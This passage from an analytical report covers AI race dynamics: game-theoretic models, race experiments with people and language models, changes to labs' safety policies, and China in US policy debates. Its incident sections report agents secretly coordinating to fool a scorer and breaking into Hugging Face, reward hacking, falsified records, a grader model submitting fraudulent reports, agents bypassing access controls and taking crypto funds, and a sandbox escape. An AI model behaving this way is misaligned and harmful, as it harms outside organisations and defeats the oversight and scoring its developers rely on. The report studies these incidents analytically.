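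| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing must choose a safety level that suits the average case. Halving enmity to 0.5 would lower the 42 percent to 23 percent. Both findings have exceptions. For example, when teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

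Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, though that would concentrate power. Another way to lower enmity is to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every company to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If the winner gives away half the winnings and the losers value those donations as highly as their own success, effective enmity falls by half, for example from 0.6 to 0.3. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can then choose complete safety. Bova and colleagues found that companies would often gain by signing, especially when the race is very dangerous. However, they admit that a company with such profits might be powerful enough to break its promise.

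### The suicide region

In the 2013 model, a team that cuts its safety makes disaster more likely and takes that into account. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which players ignore the size of the catastrophe altogether. Two countries are each ready to deploy AGI. The one that goes first pays a cost, I, and gets nearly all of the AI's value, V, if the AI works safely, which has probability π. If it doesn't, both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are then:

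- going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival go first: −(1 − π)D

The expected harm from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that V is 20, I is 10, π is 0.9 and D is 100. A country that deploys expects to lose 2, and a country that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 10, so both want to go first. If D is 1,000, the losses are 92 and 100, and both still want to go first. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of values of V at which countries deploy despite expecting a loss. A worse catastrophe widens this region. With I and π as above, it runs from about 11 to 22 when D is 100, and from about 11 to 122 when D is 1,000.

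Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race. If each country thinks its own AI is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 percent, each has an extra incentive to go first, equal to 0.1 × D, where D is the harm it expects from a catastrophe. This incentive to beat a rival it considers careless grows with D.

All this assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy at once. If both waited, neither would lose anything, which is better than losing 2. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to keep going. That may be right, but because Tan assumes that rivals won't restrain each other, the model can't be used to show it. Tan cites a 2025 paper in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the situation before the race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds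 the advantage of going first.

In Tan's model, the likelihood of a catastrophe can deter countries from racing, but its size doesn't. Smaller disasters, or "warning shots", could therefore stop the race, although Tan expects they won't. If an accident convinced both countries that the chance of a safe AI was 40 percent instead of 90, πV would fall to 8, less than the cost of 10, and neither would want to go first.

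Tan proposes holding whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage, or sharing the prize. Tan accepts that nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so liability would have to deter companies beforehand.

### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution but can still win if it is far enough ahead.

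A simplified version of the model shows why they reach a different conclusion from Tan. Suppose that the states are equally capable, that the winner takes everything, and that a state that races while its rival pauses is sure to win. A safe win adds 1 to a state's payoff, and losing control of the AI subtracts C. The table shows one state's expected payoffs.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
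|---|---|---|
| The state pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| The state races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival races, the loss from catastrophe is the same whatever the state does, so it does not affect the state's choice, as is also true for Tan. If the rival pauses, the state risks catastrophe only by racing, so pausing is better once C is more than about 2.3, or a little over twice the value of winning. Above that level, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

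Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". Their full model also includes differences in capability and uncertainty about who would win, which produce three other situations. In "Preemption", the states are close in capability and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, so both race. In "Safe Harmony", both fear catastrophe so much that they would pause whatever the other did. In "Subversion", the leader pauses but the weaker state races, hoping to overtake it. A smaller reward for winning makes a stable pause more likely, and so does moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

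This is a good answer to people who say that racing is always in a country's interest. The argument that the world is moving towards a stable pause is less convincing. The evidence offered for it is open letters and opinion polls, but governments make the decision, and leaders can value C very differently from the people who answer polls. The 15 percent comes from surveys of AI researchers about the dangers of AI in general, so it isn't an estimate of the extra danger from racing. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

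### Firms that watch each other

Countries and companies can change their minds and react to each other. In September 2026, soon after Amodei proposed a slower pace, two economists published a model of companies that do both. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum and can change speed as they go. Safety research raises the threshold below which AI is harmless, but at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more capable firm goes above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits could happen at any time.

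Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress adds 40 percent a year to its profits, that its rival's progress takes away 20 percent, and that the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, each gains an extra 0.5 × (40 − 20) = 10 percent a year. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 0.5 × 40 = 20 percent a year. If the danger is the same at any height above the threshold, there are three possible outcomes:

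- If the risk of disaster is below 10 percent a year, the extra profit outweighs the danger, and a lasting slower pace isn't stable.
- Between 10 and 20 percent, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.
- Above 20 percent, constant racing isn't stable, because even a leader whose rival never stops would gain by slowing down for a while.

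Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the threshold rose at 90 percent of full speed, a firm would give up less by waiting for it, so the cut-offs would fall to 2 and 4 percent.

The result is only partly encouraging for voluntary pacing. These firms care only about their own profits, so with the first set of numbers they would race at a 5 percent annual risk of disaster, which most other people would find intolerable. A firm already far above the threshold may also keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, but if safety research depends on having the newest models, firms would gain less from waiting.

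Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose safety advances half as fast as AI could at full speed, and a firm can hide a new model for six months. The firm could race in secret and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival noticed. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if firms reveal their progress soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as those from the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay before rivals learn of each other's progress.

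In July, the same economists had published a grimmer model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which firms can't start again once they have stopped. If each firm gets only very unreliable news of the other's progress, both may race until disaster is certain, because neither expects the other to notice in time that it has stopped. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster when each firm doubts that its rival is rational, but the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small when that trust is high.

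These findings seem to contradict the 2013 result that information is dangerous, but in that model, by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their safety level only once. They cannot reward a rival's restraint or respond to cheating, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut safety. AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so the later models are a better guide to whether they should be open about their progress.

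### How much of the danger comes from competition?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines why companies would race faster than is good for them. In this model from November 2026, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs reach that point in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule set to maximise the labs' combined payoff would extend the time to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

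The labs go faster for two reasons. One of them will win the prize anyway, but each puts effort into taking it from the others. Each lab also counts only its own share, here a third, of the danger it creates. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger it added, the chance would fall to 33 percent.

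These figures don't simply add together because each force strengthens the other. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first and 39 percent if Gan removes it second, an average of 65 percent. The average falls to 44 percent when Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent.

Even the 65 percent depends on untested assumptions. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and then made the contest just strong enough to produce that result. The common rule would limit capability research to only 0.06 percent of computing power. The labs still finish only because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, making it nearly 3,000 times larger by the end.

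The comparisons between policies are more useful than the exact percentages. With two labs, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent, and with four it is 81 percent. If one of the three labs slows to the common rule's pace alone, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound everyone. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace without any rule if they all published their discoveries immediately, since none could get ahead. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals and criminal misuse, and the only catastrophe in the model is an AI that escapes control. Publishing everything would look much worse if Gan included either omitted risk.

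Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race. This is almost true by definition, because nothing in the accord changes what a lab in the model gains by going faster. In the model, if every lab raised its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond to the lower danger by racing faster.

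The model leaves out any effect that audits might have on trust between companies. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that audits could build trust if they revealed how capable each company's unreleased models were, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

### People and language models in a race game

Models make assumptions about how players behave, and experiments can test them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the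 end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

Unsafe choices also added to the risk that the winner would lose everything. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Even at 90 percent, the temptation to choose Unsafe was strong. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe only once against a rival who always chose Safe could expect about 99.

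People chose Unsafe in 56 percent of the first five rounds. They chose it about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted a difference. They chose it somewhat more often when the maximum was 10 percent. The risk people accepted in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one, so players were also more likely to play safe after a rival had done so. The pattern is strong, but Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and it doesn't prove that one choice caused the next.

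The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often only in some versions of the analysis, and mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the round before. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment also leaves out the most important feature of the shared-catastrophe models, which is that everyone is harmed. A setback hurt only the winner, and the loser kept their points, so the experiment can't show whether people would ignore a disaster that would ruin everyone.

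Fernández Domingos and Han later joined a larger team that had language models play the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 plays by each of seven models with 340 plays by people.

| Player | Plays | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 60 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 60 | 54% |
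| People | 340 | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 60 | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 60 | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Each language model played in a narrow range of ways, while people used every pattern the researchers found.

These results don't show that Claude is careful and Gemini reckless, because the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The researchers didn't report the same test for the seven models in the comparison, so it is unclear how well those models understood the game. Instructions also affected how models played. In races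 with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last than when it was leading, but this pattern reversed when the researchers described the company's executive as fond of risk.

### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in what happens when one player slows down. Tan assumes that the rival carries on and that the catastrophe stays just as likely, so slowing down achieves nothing. In Gan's model, the rivals slow down a little too. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, they may slow down as much as the first player, provided they can see what is happening and the danger is great enough. The experiment with people fits the last two models better than Tan's assumption, since players tended to copy each other's caution as well as their risk-taking. But online volunteers playing for points are a poor substitute for governments or the heads of AI companies.

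To choose between the models, researchers would need to measure several things.

| Quantity | What depends on it | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| How long thorough safety work would take | How careful a leader can be without losing its lead | Companies' records of how long tests and repairs delayed each model |
| How rivals respond when one company slows down | Whether restraint spreads | Rivals' research spending and release dates after a company announces a delay |
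| How long companies keep new models hidden | Whether a company could cheat on a slower pace | Reports by evaluators working inside the companies |
| How much a company gains by being first | How strongly competition pushes companies to hurry | How many customers switch when a rival releases a better model |
| How likely disaster is at different speeds | Whether companies would choose to race or to pace themselves | Accidents, tests for dangerous behaviour, and forecasts |

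The lead is the easiest quantity in the table to measure, but it means little without an estimate of how long complete safety would take. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and enmity is at its maximum. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5 if complete safety would take one year of work, and 0.1 if it would take five.

The likelihood of disaster matters in nearly all the models and is the hardest quantity to measure. Companies' beliefs about it may matter even more than the true figure. If two firms both put the risk at 5 percent a year when it is really 25 percent, they could race, whereas better information would have led them to slow down. Good evidence about the danger could therefore change how companies behave, as well as show which model describes them best.

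## Has competition made AI developers less careful?

Competition has changed what AI companies promise to do. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause dangerous development, partly because of its rivals, and OpenAI reserves the right to relax its rules if a competitor neglects safety. It is less clear whether competition also caused that year's accidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Companies can be careless even when they aren't rushing, and some of the agents' behaviour might have appeared even if development had been slower.

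### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. In a passage PC Gamer quotes, it promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. It removed the promise on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

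The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. But Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and carrying on. In the press, it described the pressure as already present. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

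OpenAI added its escape clause in April 2025, writing that it may "adjust" its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, admit publicly that it was adjusting, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These are real conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

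| Date | Company | Change to its safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to pause training if safety measures fall behind |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Allows six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adds the clause about rivals and makes testing for mass persuasion voluntary |
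| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | No longer requires its ASL-3 security standard to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Removes the promise to pause, and adds public risk reports |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | Adds that it may still pause when no commitment requires it |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets its oversight trust request outside reviews of the risk reports |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Guarantees the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of nearly all |

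Most of these changes loosened a requirement, but Anthropic gave technical reasons for the ones before 2026. For example, it said that assessments every three months left its staff too little time to improve their methods. The timing of the May 2025 change looks worse, because it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard. Fortune (2025) reported the change to OpenAI's persuasion tests alongside criticism of the clause about rivals, but this doesn't show that competition caused the change.

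Anthropic still makes two promises to delay models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and both depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If all its competitors can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. Neither promise covers a close race against even one careless rival, in which case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Armstrong and colleagues' model similarly predicts that the leader will take fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

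Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he appreciated its honesty. The old commitments were never very firm, because Anthropic could rewrite them whenever it liked, and outsiders may learn more from the new risk reports than they did from those commitments. But the old policy made a pause the default, so Anthropic would have had to explain publicly why it was not pausing. Now it would have to explain this only if it had a clear lead or if all its rivals were careful.

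Laws can make a developer's precautions depend less on what its rivals do. OpenAI has published a separate framework for its duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, and it can't waive those duties even if a competitor is reckless.

### Shorter tests and worried staff

The Decoder noted that OpenAI changed its framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that some testers got less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

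Automation can explain much of this, since software can run thousands of tests overnight, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. The newspaper's report is the most direct evidence that competition made developers less careful, although it relies on anonymous sources at one company.

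Some staff have complained openly. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) recounts his warning that the people building AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Leike was describing OpenAI's priorities. Coxon's warning shows what people at the companies fear, but not that they skipped any precaution. People who resign in protest are also likely to have a darker view than those who stay.

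### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but over several days hundreds of them together broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

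OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

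The trouble started with tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its programs can't be broken in the required way. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat, and some found messages from others doing the same. They already had a way to get the right answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. They began working together to fool the scorer, and one agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

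AI agents write out their reasoning as they work, and these notes show that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Agents also falsified about 7 percent of the records investigators checked. These falsifications were small, obvious trials, and in their notes the agents mention deceiving the scorer but never a human.

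The investigation has a serious weakness. Wijk and colleagues had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that this model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

### Was OpenAI in too much of a hurry?

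OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August, and much of it supports the view that the company was careless. It had several warnings:

- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
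- On 5 July, after a shared system crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they knew about.
- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The attack began within days.

The managers handling incidents didn't understand at the time that the agents were working together. OpenAI also had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had used it mainly on its internal coding assistants. OpenAI says the version it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

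A more patient company would probably have stopped the tests in June, or paused them for longer in July. But neither report shows that OpenAI hurried because of a rival. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the outside investigation wouldn't cover the company's safeguards or its response, where any evidence of haste would be.

OpenAI trains its models partly by trial and error, with software that rewards answers it scores as correct. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that the software had rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but found a way to reach the original and copied it. The software counted this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Such cheating became more common as training went on. Developers call it reward hacking, and OpenAI says it occurs in all current frontier language models.

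The other causes are hard to remove because they are traits that companies want in models. Customers want agents that keep trying and can work in teams. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them work and the harder their tasks were. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the total (198 of 898) but 93 percent of those discussed on the board.

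More time would have helped with some of this too. OpenAI writes that many of its improved training methods were in development well before July, and that it is now applying them more widely. It also found that models tried to break into systems less than one-hundredth as often when run with the instructions and software it supplies to customers. So OpenAI already had safeguards that worked fairly well but hadn't put them on its research models. Its *Preparedness Framework* has a similar gap, because it requires safeguards before release for models with "High" abilities, but during development only for those at the more dangerous "Critical" level.

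Haste or carelessness probably explains why the attack got so far, but it explains less about why hundreds of agents were willing to take part.

### OpenAI's list and other companies' accidents

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on 26 June, an agent made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, which OpenAI found out about in September. Both agents questioned in their notes whether to continue, and the second reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned".

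These cases look mainly like alignment failures, because the models identified the ethical problem and continued anyway. The automated grader in the hospital case marked some of the agent's answers as correct, so training could have encouraged the behaviour. Yoshua Bengio gave the same explanation for the Hugging Face attack in September, writing that a cheat still earns a reward if the scoring program misses it. The delay in finding the cases is better evidence of haste than the cases themselves, since OpenAI was running more agents than it could monitor.

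The latest case on the list, from 6 October, is the most discouraging. A model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI had begun strengthening its controls months earlier, so carelessness is a less convincing explanation. The case also complicates the remedy, because companies need AI to check more work than people can read.

Outsiders found some of the cases first. In September the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered that agents had been posting messages to each other on an obscure German wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that the group then found more affected websites. On ten more sites the agents' posts were more like spam than hacking, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according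 to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

No American law required OpenAI to disclose any of this. The EU gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most serious ones, according to Fortune. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki.

Google had a different kind of accident in May 2026, when the security firm Irregular was putting Gemini, Google's main model, through a hacking exercise. The test was apparently set up wrongly, and Gemini reached the open internet and entered three companies' systems. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it took no data. Gemini was supposed to be hacking, so the incident is good evidence of sloppy preparation but only weak evidence of misalignment. *Google AI models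 broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) traces the incident to the same defects in test environments that had affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google confirmed the break-ins only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor guide to how careful it is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count is higher because it had published more. If customers and politicians punish whichever company admits the most incidents, competition will discourage disclosure even where it doesn't shorten testing.

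Both explanations could account for such accidents at several companies, because the companies all train models in similar ways and compete with each other. A developer that had these problems without facing competition would settle the question, but every frontier developer has competitors.

### Have companies also competed to be safe?

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by making safety something companies compete on. The response to Anthropic's 2023 policy supports this. OpenAI published a similar one three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. But Anthropic's current rules commit it only to making "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safety measure if the measure is clearly better and Anthropic could match it at the same cost or less. Even then, it won't necessarily delay a model. This kind of competition spreads easy precautions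 much more than those that would take months.

OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face attack suggest that companies can reduce some bad behaviour by their models without slowing down much. The safeguards that cut attempted break-ins more than a hundredfold already existed. OpenAI also offers customers a second model that checks an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the parts of the attack it examined.

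OpenAI ran these experiments on its own models and already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Safeguards like these also restrain a model without undoing what it learned in training, so the experiments are better evidence that companies can contain misbehaviour than that they can remove the underlying tendency.

OpenAI has slowed down on its own, at least briefly. According to Mowshowitz, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". This counts against the idea, which Semafor attributes to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that no company can slow down without help from regulators. Astra still became OpenAI's flagship model. But two weeks is a short delay, and OpenAI's safety failures were already public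 when it paused.

On 25 July 2026, OpenAI also stopped training and running the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it, and moved the copies into restricted storage. It privately told JFrog about the flaws in JFrog's software that its agents had exploited, and helped check the repairs.

This is good evidence that a company will give up a capable model, at least for a time, once the danger is clear. It is weaker evidence about the pace of development, because OpenAI never intended to release that model and stopped it only after the attack.

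### Does early release make AI safer?

OpenAI's main safety argument for releasing models early, which it calls "iterative deployment", is that the public, governments and developers meet weak systems before strong ones. They can find problems while the damage is small and adapt in time for the next model. If a company instead kept its work secret until it had something very powerful, everyone would have to adjust at once.

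Hannah Sheahan of OpenAI argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) that some failures appear only when many people use a model in ways its developers didn't anticipate. Sheahan describes using another AI model to read how users react in their conversations, which can reveal failures even when nobody had a test for them.

OpenAI's GPT-4o illustrates how releasing a model can reveal its faults but may also harm users. In April 2025 an update made the model flatter its users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Release had revealed the problem, and OpenAI could reverse the update because the model ran on its own computers. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes the fault to training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The essay also links GPT-4o to delusions and suicides among users, even after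 OpenAI withdrew the update.

The Hugging Face attack fits the argument less well. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a slower release schedule wouldn't have prevented the attack, and an earlier release wasn't needed to reveal the problem. OpenAI had also developed much better safeguards for the models its customers used than for its research models, which suggests that having customers had made it more careful.

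Iterative deployment also depends on being able to undo a mistake. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but nobody can recall an open-weight model or a pathogen made with AI's help.

Iterative deployment is a good reason to advance in small steps and to wait between them, but it offers little support for speed. Developers have to notice a failure, understand it and correct it before they build something much stronger. At OpenAI, agents were passing each other notes in May, and in July agents with similar habits attacked another company. The people in charge could have learned from the first incident, but the next test started before they had.

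### Would a pause in 2023 have helped?

Amodei uses a similar idea to explain why he wants a slower pace now but didn't in 2023. He suggests that extra time would have been of little use then, because the models couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He writes that studying them to learn how to align powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

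He is largely right about technical research. Nobody in 2023 could have watched 1,200 agents organise themselves to deceive a scorer. A six-month pause would also have delayed the whole schedule by about six months, without lengthening the period that matters most to researchers, between the first models worth studying and the first that could do catastrophic harm.

But the claim is too sweeping. Reward hacking, a major cause of the Hugging Face attack, was already well known in 2023, and OpenAI had described it in 2016. Researchers could have used a pause to build better scorers and look for tasks with no solution. Amodei also works for a company that a pause would have stopped just as it was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

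His argument has even less force against the pause letter's other purpose, to allow time for shared safety rules and outside audits, because that work didn't need stronger models. When OpenAI explained in September 2026, three and a half years after the letter, why it hadn't told the public about the German wiki, it said that AI developers "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A six-month pause in 2023 might not have produced such a standard either.

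## How has the race with China been used in US policy debates?

Congress could have written the standard for reporting misaligned AI that OpenAI said was missing. But since 2018, companies and politicians have repeatedly warned that proposed rules for American technology companies would help China. Others have used the same warning to ask for military spending, limits on chip sales to China, and permission to sell China more chips. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. That is an exaggeration, because although the argument has helped win money and export controls, it has often failed to stop new laws, especially in the states.

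### Early warnings

In July 2017, China's State Council issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed to "build China's first-mover advantage" in AI and make China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) called the 2030 goal attention-grabbing in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*.

The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the AI competition with China to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars from the government for OpenAI in 2017, warning intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

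Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook used competition with China to argue against regulation in April 2018, when the Senate questioned him after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked what kinds of regulation would not help. Zuckerberg said companies should get special consent for face recognition, but that American companies had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" (VentureBeat, *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook’s biggest problems*). A press photographer's picture of his private notes shows that he planned to tell any senator who suggested breaking up Facebook that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

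Congress did not break up Facebook or pass a general privacy law. It is hard to say how much the argument about China contributed, because Congress had failed to pass such a law for years before anyone mentioned China.

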